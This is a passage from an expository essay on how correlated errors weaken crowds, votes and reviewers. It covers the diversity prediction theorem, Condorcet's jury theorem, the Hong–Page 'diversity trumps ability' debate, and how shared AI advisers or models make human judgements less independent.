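# Independence of errors, the diversity prediction theorem and correlated AI mistakes

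## Why independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

When many people estimate the same quantity, the average of their answers is often closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. Some people guess too high and others too low, so part of their error cancels. Markets, juries and panels of reviewers all rely on some version of this effect, known as the wisdom of crowds. It depends on people making different mistakes. If everyone consults the same expert or AI model before answering, they all pick up the same mistake, and averaging cannot remove it. We can calculate how much accuracy a group loses when its members' errors are correlated. A shared adviser may still make up for that loss if it is accurate enough.

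The best-known example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed how much a live ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 legible guesses and reported that the middle one was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found copying errors in Galton's papers and corrected these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, so it matched the ox's weight to the pound, although the guesses had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from their mean) of about 62 lb.

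One ox proves little, since luck may account for the last few pounds. Galton noted that the guesses were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", meaning that nobody had told the crowd what to think, but he did not assume they were wholly independent. Some competitors probably used whatever information they could pick up, and he thought the lopsided spread of the guesses might come partly from people using a small number of methods or formulas. When many people share a method, their errors can stop being independent.

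The algebra below uses four terms. An *error* is the difference between an answer and the truth or, for a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer. *Bias* is the part of the error that persists on average over repeated judgements. For example, a butcher who guesses 20 lb too high on average has a bias of +20 lb, even if his individual guesses vary widely. Two people's errors are *independent* if knowing one person's error does not help you predict the other's. The *error correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly two people's errors move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. It is negative when one person tends to overestimate when the other underestimates. Negative correlations help a group even more than independence does, but in a large group the average correlation can be only slightly negative, because across all pairs of n people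 it cannot fall below −1/(n−1).

### The diversity prediction theorem

Let θ be the truth, s₁ to sₙ the answers of n people, and c the mean of those answers. Start with one person's error and split it at the group mean:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Square both sides:

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Now average over all n people. The last term is the same for everyone, so averaging leaves it alone. In the middle term, 2(c − θ) is also the same for everyone, and it multiplies the average of (sᵢ − c). That average is zero, because answers above their own mean exactly balance answers below it. The middle term vanishes, and what remains is

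average of (sᵢ − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − c)² + (c − θ)²

Rearranged:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's mean. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals. The last term, the *prediction diversity*, is the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. The social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls this the diversity prediction theorem and summarizes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Earlier, in the 1990s, Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* derived the same equation for an *ensemble*, which combines several models' answers into one, and called the last term the ambiguity. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the equation can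 also be proved geometrically, because it is Pythagoras's theorem. If the n answers are treated as a single point in n-dimensional space, the line from that point to the group mean meets the line from the group mean to the truth at a right angle.

Suppose three people guess 90, 105 and 120 for a quantity whose true value is 100. Their errors are −10, 5 and 20. The squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The mean guess is 105, and the individual guesses lie 15, 0 and 15 away from it, so the diversity is (225 + 0 + 225)/3 = 150. By the theorem, the squared error of the mean guess is 175 − 150 = 25, which matches the direct calculation, (105 − 100)² = 25.

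Suppose an adviser tells all three that the answer is 112, and they copy it. Each person's squared error is now 144. The average individual error has fallen from 175 to 144, so the typical member has improved by this measure, but diversity has fallen to zero and the group's squared error has risen from 25 to 144. The middle row of the table shows a milder case, in which each person moves only halfway towards the adviser's answer.

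| Guesses | Average squared error | Prediction diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 105, 120 (own judgement) | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| 101, 108.5, 116 (halfway to the adviser) | 109.75 | 37.5 | 72.25 |
| 112, 112, 112 (copying the adviser) | 144 | 0 | 144 |

Moving halfway is the best of the three policies for the individuals, but it still nearly triples the group's squared error. A person who does not know whether her own guess is the 90, the 105 or the 120 is right to expect the adviser's answer to have a smaller squared error than hers.

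If every member copies the adviser, the group's squared error becomes the adviser's own, so the group gains only if that is below 25, which means the adviser is off by less than 5. If the adviser's squared error is between 25 and 175, copying makes the average member more accurate but the group less accurate. The width of that range, 150, is the diversity that copying removes. For any set of answers, the diversity equals the gap between the members' average squared error and the group's squared error.

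The example makes the adviser look a little better than it should. Two of the three people get worse by copying (their errors of 10 and 5 both become 12), and the average falls only because the third was off by 20 and squaring counts large errors heavily. In plain distance from the truth, the average individual error rises slightly, from 11.7 to 12. The theorem needs squared error or a similar measure. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, proves that the equation holds for all Bregman divergences and no other measures of distance. This family includes squared distance and a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. A weaker result holds for a much wider class, the strictly convex measures. With these, the error of the mean is smaller than the members' average error, unless they all gave the same answer.

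Page applies the equation to Galton's contest and gets 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4, where the terms are the squared error of the mean, the average squared error of the individual guesses, and their diversity. The exact figures look doubtful. Squaring the standard deviation that Wallis reports gives a diversity of about 3,831, and with the corrected weight of the ox, the error of the mean is zero to the nearest pound. Both sets of figures still show large individual errors that almost entirely cancel.

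The theorem is an identity. The derivation above assumed nothing about how people arrived at their answers, so the theorem holds for independent guesses, copied guesses, lies and random numbers. It does not show that increasing diversity makes a group more accurate, because the same answers determine both the diversity and the average error, and changing one usually changes the other. Changing the guess of 120 in the example to 180 raises diversity from 150 to 1,550, but it also raises the average squared error from 175 to 2,175, so the squared error of the mean rises from 25 to 625.

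Romaniega presses this point against Page, with an example of his own in which diversity more than triples while the group's squared error grows over fortyfold. He quotes a lecture in which Page explained the madness of crowds by the same equation: for the collective error to be large, average error must be large and diversity small. The second half of that does not follow. In the example just given the collective error is 625 and the diversity is larger still. Romaniega grants that Page states the matter correctly elsewhere, and the correct statement is easy to give: of two groups with the *same* average individual error, the more diverse one has the more accurate mean. (Page's name is also attached to the Hong–Page theorem, which is a different result about groups that search for a solution by turns and, as Shalizi, in *The Logic of Diversity*, stresses, is not a matter of averaging independent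 guesses.)

A more diverse ensemble can still be less accurate. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of small neural networks and ensembles of larger ones to recognise images from a standard test set, then used a generalised version of the theorem to split each ensemble's error into parts. The small networks disagreed with one another much more, but the ensembles of larger networks had lower error because the greater accuracy of each network outweighed the lost disagreement.

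Anyone can compute the diversity without knowing the truth, because it depends only on the answers. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that strong disagreement guarantees that the members are, on average, far from the truth. The group's squared error cannot be negative, so the average individual squared error must be at least as large as the diversity. Agreement, however, does not guarantee accuracy, since the three people who all answer 112 agree perfectly and are all wrong by 12. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that a million identical networks hold no more information than one of them, and the same is true of a million people who all read out the same reply.

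### Where independence comes in

The theorem describes one set of answers to one question. To see what independence contributes, we have to ask how large the group's error will be on average over many questions. Suppose each person's answer is the truth, plus a bias b, plus a fluctuation eᵢ:

sᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

Each person's fluctuations average zero over many questions and have variance σ² (the average of their squares). The fluctuations of any two people have the same correlation ρ. The error of the group's mean is b plus the average of the group's fluctuations, so its expected square is b² plus the variance of that average.

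That variance takes one step to find. Squaring the sum of n fluctuations produces n² products. In n of them a fluctuation meets itself and contributes σ² on average. In the other n(n−1) it meets somebody else's and contributes ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives

expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²(1/n + (n−1)ρ/n)

Page's slides give the general form, which replaces σ² and ρσ² with the average variance and average covariance of the members. Wood and colleagues trace the version for ensembles of models to work by Ueda and Nakano in 1996. If people have different biases, b is the average of those biases, so biases in opposite directions cancel and only the average bias remains.

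With ρ = 0 the formula shrinks to b² + σ²/n, and this is where the wisdom of crowds comes from. Ten times as many people means a tenth of the variance. With ρ above zero it helps to write the same expression differently:

b² + ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n

Only the last term shrinks as the group grows, while ρσ² stays the same. To see why, we can split each person's fluctuation into two parts, one shared by everyone on that question and one private. When the correlation is ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the private part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The private parts tend to cancel when we average the answers, but the shared part is the same in every answer, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

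Suppose a crowd the size of Galton's, 787 people, makes unbiased guesses with errors that have a standard deviation of 60 lb. The mean guess will typically miss by about 2 lb if the errors are independent, and by about 27 lb if their correlation is 0.2. Nobody could tell from the cards for a single ox which kind of crowd this is, because the shared part of the error shifts all the cards together and doesn't change their spread. Detecting it requires many questions with known answers, to check whether people tend to be wrong on the same ones.

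A convenient way to express the loss is the *effective number of judges*: the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as that of the correlated group. Leave bias aside, set σ²/m equal to σ²(1/n + (n−1)ρ/n), and solve for m:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

For 1,000 people at ρ = 0.2, m is 1,000/200.8, or about 5, so the average of their estimates has about the same error variance as the average of 5 independent estimates. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

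| Error correlation ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | No limit on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a small correlation between errors can greatly reduce the benefit of a large group. At ρ = 0.01, which would be hard to notice between any two people, averaging 1,000 judges is only as good as averaging 91 independent ones. In a group of ten, the same correlation hardly matters. A correlation that looks harmless in a committee can therefore badly weaken the collective judgment of a whole profession or electorate. This is also why it matters so much how strongly the errors of different AI models correlate in practice.

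Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same effect in a more general setting. When the sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, a dependent set is equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very fast, and that positive dependence can seriously reduce precision. The formula for m above is the special case in which everyone has the same variance, every pair has the same correlation and every answer gets equal weight. Real groups are less uniform, and a better weighting can recover some of what a plain average loses, but it cannot recover information that none of the answers contain.

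A common adviser makes independent errors correlated. Suppose 1,000 unbiased people with independent errors of variance σ² all consult one adviser, who is exactly as accurate as any one of them and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Each person averages her own estimate with the adviser's, which cuts her error variance from σ² to σ²/2. But half of the remaining variance comes from the adviser's error, which everyone shares, so ρ is 0.5 and the effective number of judges is about 2. Although each person is now more accurate, the expected squared error of the group's mean rises about 250-fold, from σ²/1,000 to slightly more than σ²/4.

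If the 1,000 people share a bias, however, averaging their estimates removes most of the error from their independent fluctuations but leaves all of b². An adviser without that bias may then do better alone than the whole crowd.

This also clears up the relation between independence and diversity. Each member's expected squared error is b² + σ², whatever ρ is. Subtract the expected squared error of the mean, and by the theorem the difference has to be the expected diversity:

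expected diversity = (1−ρ)σ²(n−1)/n

So correlation hurts the group by shrinking its diversity, and more diversity helps here because b and σ² stay fixed while ρ changes. Wood and colleagues' general result has the same condition. Greater diversity lowers the expected error only when bias and variance are held fixed. The condition held almost perfectly in one of their experiments, which combined decision trees that were each trained on a different random sample of Californian housing data. As they added trees, the average bias and variance of the trees did not change, diversity rose, and all of the improvement came from diversity. When they kept the number of trees at ten and made each tree deeper, all three quantities changed, and more diversity no longer meant less error in any simple way.

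### Votes on yes-or-no questions

Many important judgements are choices between two options, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether to approve a drug, and cannot be averaged. The Marquis de Condorcet published the corresponding result for these judgements in 1785, before Galton's work. Suppose that an odd number n of voters each have the same probability p, above one half, of being right, and that they err independently. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right increases with n and approaches certainty.

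Suppose two voters join an odd-sized group, and each voter is independently right with probability p. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. In that case, we can treat one existing voter as decisive and the others as tied. The newcomers correct a wrong majority if the decisive voter is wrong and both newcomers are right, which has probability (1−p)p². They overturn a right majority if the decisive voter is right and both newcomers are wrong, which has probability p(1−p)². The first probability is larger, and the larger group therefore more accurate, exactly when p is above one half.

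If voters err independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and with 101 voters it is right about 2% of the time.

If all 101 voters copy one source that is right 80% of the time, they effectively cast a single vote. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%. Adding voters no longer helps, since a thousand voters copying the same source would also be right 80% of the time. They would be unanimous whether the source was right or wrong, so the size of the majority would not help identify the errors.

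Copying can make the majority less accurate even when only some voters do it. Suppose each voter follows the source with probability q and otherwise votes on her own judgement. When the source is wrong, each voter is right with probability (1−q)p, and if this probability is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost sure to be wrong. For p = 0.6, that happens when q exceeds one sixth. With 101 voters and q = 1/4, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 83%.

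Voters can also share errors without copying each other, because they look at the same evidence. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions, which are fair, and only 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading, as when an innocent defendant looks guilty to nearly everybody. The voters err independently on any one question, and each is right 60% of the time overall, as before. But a majority of 101 voters is almost always right on the fair questions and almost never right on the misleading ones, so it is right 80% of the time instead of 98%, and a larger jury would not help. This happens even though the correlation between two voters' mistakes across all questions is only about 0.17. This is the standard difficulty with applying Condorcet's theorem to real juries and electorates. Independence may be plausible on a single question, but there is no guarantee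 that voters are better than a coin toss on that question. They may well be better than a coin toss on average across questions, but then their errors are no longer independent.

People who combine neural networks face the same obstacle. In 1990, Hansen and Salamon proved a version of the result for neural networks. If the average error rate on an input is below 50% and the networks err independently, the ensemble's expected error on that input goes to zero as the number of networks grows. *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* repeats the theorem but adds that such assumptions rarely hold in practice.

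Shared errors are also worse under voting than under averaging, because a majority can do worse than its average member, while the mean's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. On the misleading questions in the example, the average voter is right 20% of the time and the majority practically never. Wood and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever rule combines the votes, the gap between the average member's error and the group's error depends on the true answer, so no measure of disagreement alone can determine its size. The 70% voters and the 20% voters disagree among themselves to a similar extent, but that disagreement raises the majority's accuracy 30 percentage points above the average voter's on the fair questions and lowers it 20 points below on the misleading ones.

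## Can a diverse group beat a group of the best?

Averaging and voting combine answers that people have already reached. A group can also search for a solution in turns, each member trying to improve on the last one's work, as engineers do when they pass a design around. Differences between members also help such a group, because someone who approaches the problem differently may find an improvement when everybody else is stuck. Page, in *Making the Difference*, calls this superadditivity, meaning that a combination of problem-solving tools can achieve more than the tools do separately. By contrast, differences help in the diversity prediction theorem because errors cancel.

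Hong and Page (2004) make a much bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Suppose an organisation wants to hire a team of twenty for a hard problem, and its 1,000 applicants all score between 60% and 90% on a test. Hong and Page argued that, under certain conditions, twenty applicants chosen at random will do better than twenty of the top scorers, because the top scorers tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. They summarised this as "diversity trumps ability", and the phrase spread widely. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists citations of Hong and Page's paper in work on tuberculosis programmes, in a university's case for a diversity requirement and in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

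Hong and Page supported the claim with a theorem and a computer experiment, which are less closely related than they suggest in their paper.

### The theorem

Let X be a finite set of possible solutions, and let V(x) be the value of solution x, from 0 to 1. Exactly one solution, x*, has the value 1. A problem-solver is a rule φ that leads from any starting solution x to the solution φ(x) where that solver stops. A solver's ability is the average of V(φ(x)) over all starting solutions. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the group finishes when no member can move further.

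The theorem has four conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x. A second attempt by the same solver changes nothing: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult. For every solver φ there is some starting point x from which it fails to reach the best solution, so φ(x) ≠ x*.
- The solvers are diverse. For every x other than x*, the pool contains some φ with φ(x) ≠ x, so at least one solver can move on from there.
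- One solver has a higher average than all the others.

Hong and Page considered solvers drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed and every solver having some chance of selection. They proved that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperform the best N₁ from a separate draw of N.

A small example from Romaniega meets all the conditions. There are four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Solver 1 can get from A to B and from C to D. Solver 2 can only get from B to C, and solver 3 only from A to B. A group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck.

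| Group | Where it gets stuck short of D | Average value reached |
|---|---|---|
| Solver 1, or any number of copies of it | B | 0.75 |
| Solver 2 | A and C | 0.69 |
| Solver 3 | B and C | 0.69 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | B | 0.75 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | C | 0.81 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | nowhere | 1 |

Solver 3 adds nothing to solver 1, because both get stuck at B. The two weaker solvers, 2 and 3, together average 0.81, which beats the 0.75 that solver 1 averages alone or with solver 3. Romaniega uses the same example to argue that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1, but this seems to be a slip, since solvers 2 and 3 do. So weaker solvers can beat a stronger one by complementing each other, but the best pair is still solvers 1 and 2, because solver 2 can help where solver 1 fails.

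The proof handles the two groups separately. For the random group, let m be the probability of drawing the rarest solver in the pool. At any solution other than x*, at least one solver can improve on it, so the chance that a randomly drawn solver is stuck there is at most 1 − m. The chance that N₁ independently drawn solvers are all stuck there is at most (1 − m) to the power N₁, which shrinks towards zero as N₁ grows. Because there are only finitely many solutions, a large enough random group can almost certainly improve on every solution except x*.

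The single best solver appears in the draw in proportion to its probability, so as N grows while N₁ stays fixed, the draw eventually contains more than N₁ copies of it. The group of the best then consists of N₁ copies of the same solver. The second copy starts where the first one stopped and, because φ(φ(x)) = φ(x), stays there. The whole group therefore performs exactly as well as one copy, which by the difficulty condition sometimes fails. Hong and Page acknowledge that the exact copies are an artefact of this simplified version with finitely many solutions, and refer to a more general version in which the best solvers are similar but not identical.

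### How much the theorem proves

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both halves of the paper in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, which restates the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, with solver 1 the best. If you throw the die fifty times, the fifty solvers you get will almost certainly include all six (the chance that any is missing is below 0.1%). If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, all fifty will be copies of solver 1, because face 1 will have come up about 1,700 times.

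Stated this way, the result is unsurprising, because the theorem assumes that all the solvers together always find the best solution and that no single solver does. Thompson concludes that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its hypotheses. Romaniega shows how directly the conclusion follows from them by proving a version without copies or random draws, in which all the solvers together outperform the best one alone under the same conditions. The original proof uses probability theory only to show that the random draw will eventually include everyone needed and that the other draw will eventually fill up with copies.

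The theorem doesn't cover the hiring example, because its "best" group is made of copies of one solver, while the twenty top scorers among 1,000 applicants are twenty different people. Thompson points out that to use the theorem, an employer would have to hire from a pool containing many clones of each applicant. Romaniega adds that if we forbid repeats when choosing the best, the theorem can fail, because the group of the best may then contain all the solvers that make the random group successful. The theorem in effect compares the single top scorer with a group large enough to include whoever is needed to beat that person, whereas Hong and Page set out to compare twenty top scorers with twenty random applicants.

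The original statement also contained an error. The diversity condition requires only that some solver move away from x, which a solver can do without improving anything if another solution has the same value. Thompson gives an example with three solvers who meet every stated condition but together do no better than the best of them alone. Requiring that no two solutions have the same value fixes this. The theorem also requires one solver to be strictly best. Hong and Page thought this would hold automatically when all values differ and all starting points are equally likely, but Romaniega constructs a case where two solvers tie for first place and together always find x*, so no group can beat them. Ties matter in practice because no real test can separate the top candidates exactly, and a group chosen from several near-equals need not consist of copies of one solver.

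The condition that copies add nothing is also an odd description of people. In Thompson's illustration, ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, while ten people would divide up the walls. The condition fits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it fits today's language models only roughly, because their output is usually partly random and a second run may succeed where the first failed. More runs help little, though, on a problem that the model gets wrong nearly every time.

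### Ability in the assumptions

Romaniega's main argument is that the theorem relies on ability much more than its slogan suggests. It makes strong assumptions about the competence of everyone in the pool: no solver makes a solution worse, and every solver recognises the best solution on reaching it and stays there. Even the diversity condition is partly about ability. Since no solver can lower the value, and no two values are equal, a solver who moves away from a solution must improve on it. So the condition requires that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can do better, not merely think differently.

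To show how much depends on this, Romaniega changes the assumptions and proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In his version, members can disagree, and one can undo another's suggestion, leaving the group deadlocked. He shows that a group with little diversity, whose members never make things worse, does better than a fully diverse group that has lost the smallest possible amount of ability. In the four-solution example, if solvers 1 and 2 are joined by a member who mistakes D for a poor solution and always moves the group back to A, the group will keep returning to D and leaving it.

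He doesn't offer his theorem as a finding about society, and it would be a mistake to read it as one, because his assumptions favour ability about as much as Hong and Page's favour diversity. His theorem shows that the choice of assumptions determines which group does better, so an employer can't use either theorem to decide whom to hire.

### The experiment

The computer experiment is closer to the hiring question, because it compares the ten best solvers, all different, with ten random ones. Hong and Page arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) first checks the point one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks four places ahead of its current position, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of its three steps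 leads to a higher value. The order of the steps matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. Solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

In one typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best solvers averaged 87.1 individually and 93.2 as a group. Ten random solvers averaged 85.6 individually but 94.7 as a group. The table gives the averages over 50 runs, including a version with steps of up to 20, which allows 6,840 solvers. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers as the share of positions in which their lists differ.

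| Group size and longest step | Score of the best | Score of random solvers | Diversity of the best | Diversity of random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random groups won every comparison. Thompson reproduced the result, and Grim and colleagues found that nine random solvers beat the nine best on 97.6% of 1,000 random rings. But the margins were only one to three points, and the solvers hardly differed in ability. The best of the 1,320 solvers scored just three points higher than the worst, so choosing at random gave up very little ability. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if some members of the pool were much better than others, as is common among people.

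The experiment is also not an instance of the theorem. Thompson notes that every solver will get stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest is within one step. With steps of up to 20 on a ring of 2,000 points, the highest is that close on only about 1% of rings. On the rest, the diversity condition fails, and even all 6,840 solvers together wouldn't always find the top. Grim and colleagues accept this, and treat the experiment as the main support for the claim and the theorem as a partial explanation.

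### Diversity or randomness?

Thompson's other objection to the experiment was that the random groups might have succeeded because of their randomness. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test this, she built groups of ten with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. If diversity were the cause, these groups should have beaten the random ones, but every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

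The replies to her vary in strength. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and thinks she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds value in her point about randomness. His charge against her mathematical criticisms goes too far, since her counterexample to the original wording is correct. Singer answered the point about randomness in a separate article, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, and his joint paper with Grim gives the reply in detail. They argue that *coverage* is what helps a group, meaning the number of different step sizes its members have between them. Groups they built to maximise coverage, without any random choice, did significantly better than random ones.

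The lists that Thompson printed help to show why this reply works. Her ten best solvers included (10, 6, 17), (17, 10, 6) and (6, 10, 17). The first two differ in every position, so they are completely diverse by Hong and Page's measure. But whether a solver is stuck at a point depends only on which steps it has, not on their order, so all three have exactly the same sticking points. Her ten best solvers had 10 of the 20 step sizes between them, while her ten random solvers had 19, though ten random solvers have about 16 on average. The diversity totals she calculated for the two groups were much closer, at 120 and 131 out of a possible 135.

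Coverage also explains roughly how large the advantage is. A group with c different step sizes can get stuck only at a point that is higher than c others. On a random ring, such points average 100(c + 1)/(c + 2), which is about 92 for 10 step sizes and 95 for 19. The groups in the experiment finished a little higher, partly because more starting places lead to high points. So Thompson was right that the original measure of diversity was poor, but wrong to conclude that diversity had nothing to do with the result.

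### When the best are experts

Grim and colleagues defend the experiment against Thompson but reject its use as an argument against experts. On a random ring, the value of one point doesn't help predict the values of its neighbours, and success on one ring doesn't predict success on another. On the first ring they examined, all nine best solvers had the steps 4 and 12. On the next two rings, none of the best nine had either step. These solvers are lucky rather than expert, because an expert can be expected to do well on the next problem of the same kind too.

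To model expertise, they smoothed the rings by giving random heights only to points some distance apart and joining those points with straight slopes, so that a solver could make progress by climbing. Performance on one ring then did predict performance on another of the same smoothness, and nearly all the best solvers had a step of 1, which is useful for climbing any slope. With steps of up to 12, the group of the best scored higher once the random heights were more than about four places apart on average. The difference was small, for example 0.760 against 0.756 at an average spacing of six.

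Random groups regained the advantage when solvers had a wider range of steps to draw on. At a spacing of eight, this happened when the longest possible step reached 24, and in general it happened when the longest step was about three times the spacing. In tests with groups of three, six and nine, the best solvers had the advantage in smaller groups and random solvers had it in larger ones. A plausible reason is that a larger random group leaves out fewer useful steps. These patterns all come from one artificial model. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that the models cannot provide reliable evidence of whether and when diversity beats ability.

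### What survives

A modest version of the claim holds up, which is that the best individuals don't always make the best team. Hong and Page's model shows this as a matter of logic, and the four-solution example is enough to make the same point, since solvers 2 and 3 beat solvers 1 and 3. Mayo-Wilson, in comments on the result, contrasts this with a relay team, for which a coach should obviously choose the fastest runners. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that although the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, real groups do benefit from "baton-passing", where one person takes over when another gets stuck. He also grants that diversity "doesn't really trump ability".

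That verdict seems right. More copies of a good solver don't help where that solver gets stuck, but a weaker solver who can make progress there does. This doesn't make a random team better than a carefully chosen one. Hong and Page write that an ideal group would consist of able people who are also diverse, and an employer who knows where the best candidate struggles can look for someone good at exactly that. The limited research on actual groups doesn't support the slogan either. According to the studies reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity tends to matter more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, but less when they solve difficult technical problems, the kind of task closest to Hong and Page's model.

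Baton-passing also works only if the group can recognise an improvement. In the model, everyone can see which of two solutions has the higher value, much as engineers can test two engines or mathematicians can check a proof. One member's success is then enough for the whole group. A jury has no such test of guilt, so a juror who has the right answer may lose the vote. Duijf notes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that researchers have studied diversity in search and prediction, but have not systematically studied how it trades off against expertise when small groups deliberate on yes-or-no questions.

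## The case for keeping decision-makers independent

When nobody can test an answer directly, as with a verdict or many diagnoses, institutions have someone else check it. Patients get second opinions, convicted defendants appeal, and journals send a manuscript to two or three referees. A second look helps only if the second person tends to notice what the first missed, so it is less useful when both rely on the same source, even a good one.

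### Two checks

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in the work they read. Score a reviewer 1 for every fault missed and 0 for every fault caught. Each reviewer's scores then have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The covariance of the two sets of scores is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault, minus 0.1². By the definition of correlation it is also 0.09ρ. Therefore

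chance that both miss = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

The *joint failure rate*, written β (beta), is the share of cases on which every member of a group is wrong. For two reviewers who are each wrong on 10% of cases, it is 1% if their errors are independent. It rises to 5.5% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and to 10% if ρ is 1, because the second reviewer then catches none of the first one's errors.

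An appeal against a wrong decision succeeds only if the second judge doesn't repeat the first one's error. In this example, the second reviewer catches a share 0.9(1 − ρ) of the faults the first one missed, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That is 90% if the errors are independent and 45% if ρ = 0.5.

Now suppose both reviewers start using the same AI model, which halves each one's miss rate to 5% but raises ρ from 0 to 0.5. The share of faults that both miss rises from 1% to 2.6%. To bring it back to 1% with ρ still at 0.5, each reviewer would have to miss only about 2% of faults. Each reviewer's own record improves, so someone would have to compare the two records fault by fault to discover the problem.

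Adding more reviewers who use the same model may not help either. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, made up of 5% that everyone using the model misses and another 5% that each reviewer misses independently, then two reviewers both miss 5.3% of faults and three all miss 5.01%. Three fully independent reviewers with the same 10% miss rate would all miss 0.1%.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the same problem for people who apply to several lenders or employers. If one model wrongly rejects an applicant with probability q, k models trained on separate data all reject her with probability q^k. If the models share training data, applying to k of them may help her little more than applying to one. Some errors come from random choices in the training procedure, and retraining on the same data with new random choices can correct those. But if the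 data contain nobody like her, every model trained on them may wrongly reject her, and retraining gives little protection without more data.

Independent reviewers also block sound work more often than correlated ones do. If two reviewers each object to 10% of sound work, and a single objection is enough to block it, they block 19% of sound work when their errors are independent and 14.5% when their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5. So the argument for independence is strongest where letting a fault through is much worse than blocking sound work.

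Human reviewers may also start out with correlated errors (ρ > 0). *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two board-certified dermatologists with two AI models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish which were malignant. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than independence would predict, and the dermatologists more so than the models. This seems to be partly because some lesions are hard for everybody. On the images that both doctors got right, the models' errors overlapped no more than chance would predict. Banning shared AI models wouldn't remove the correlation that comes from hard cases.

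### How copying wears diversity down

People can lose their independence by imitating whoever is doing well, even without a central adviser. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated 101 agents who predict by majority vote whether an outcome will be good or bad. The outcome depends on five equally important yes-or-no attributes. Looking at an attribute reduces an agent's payoff, so an agent does best by looking at only one, and is then right 68.75% of the time.

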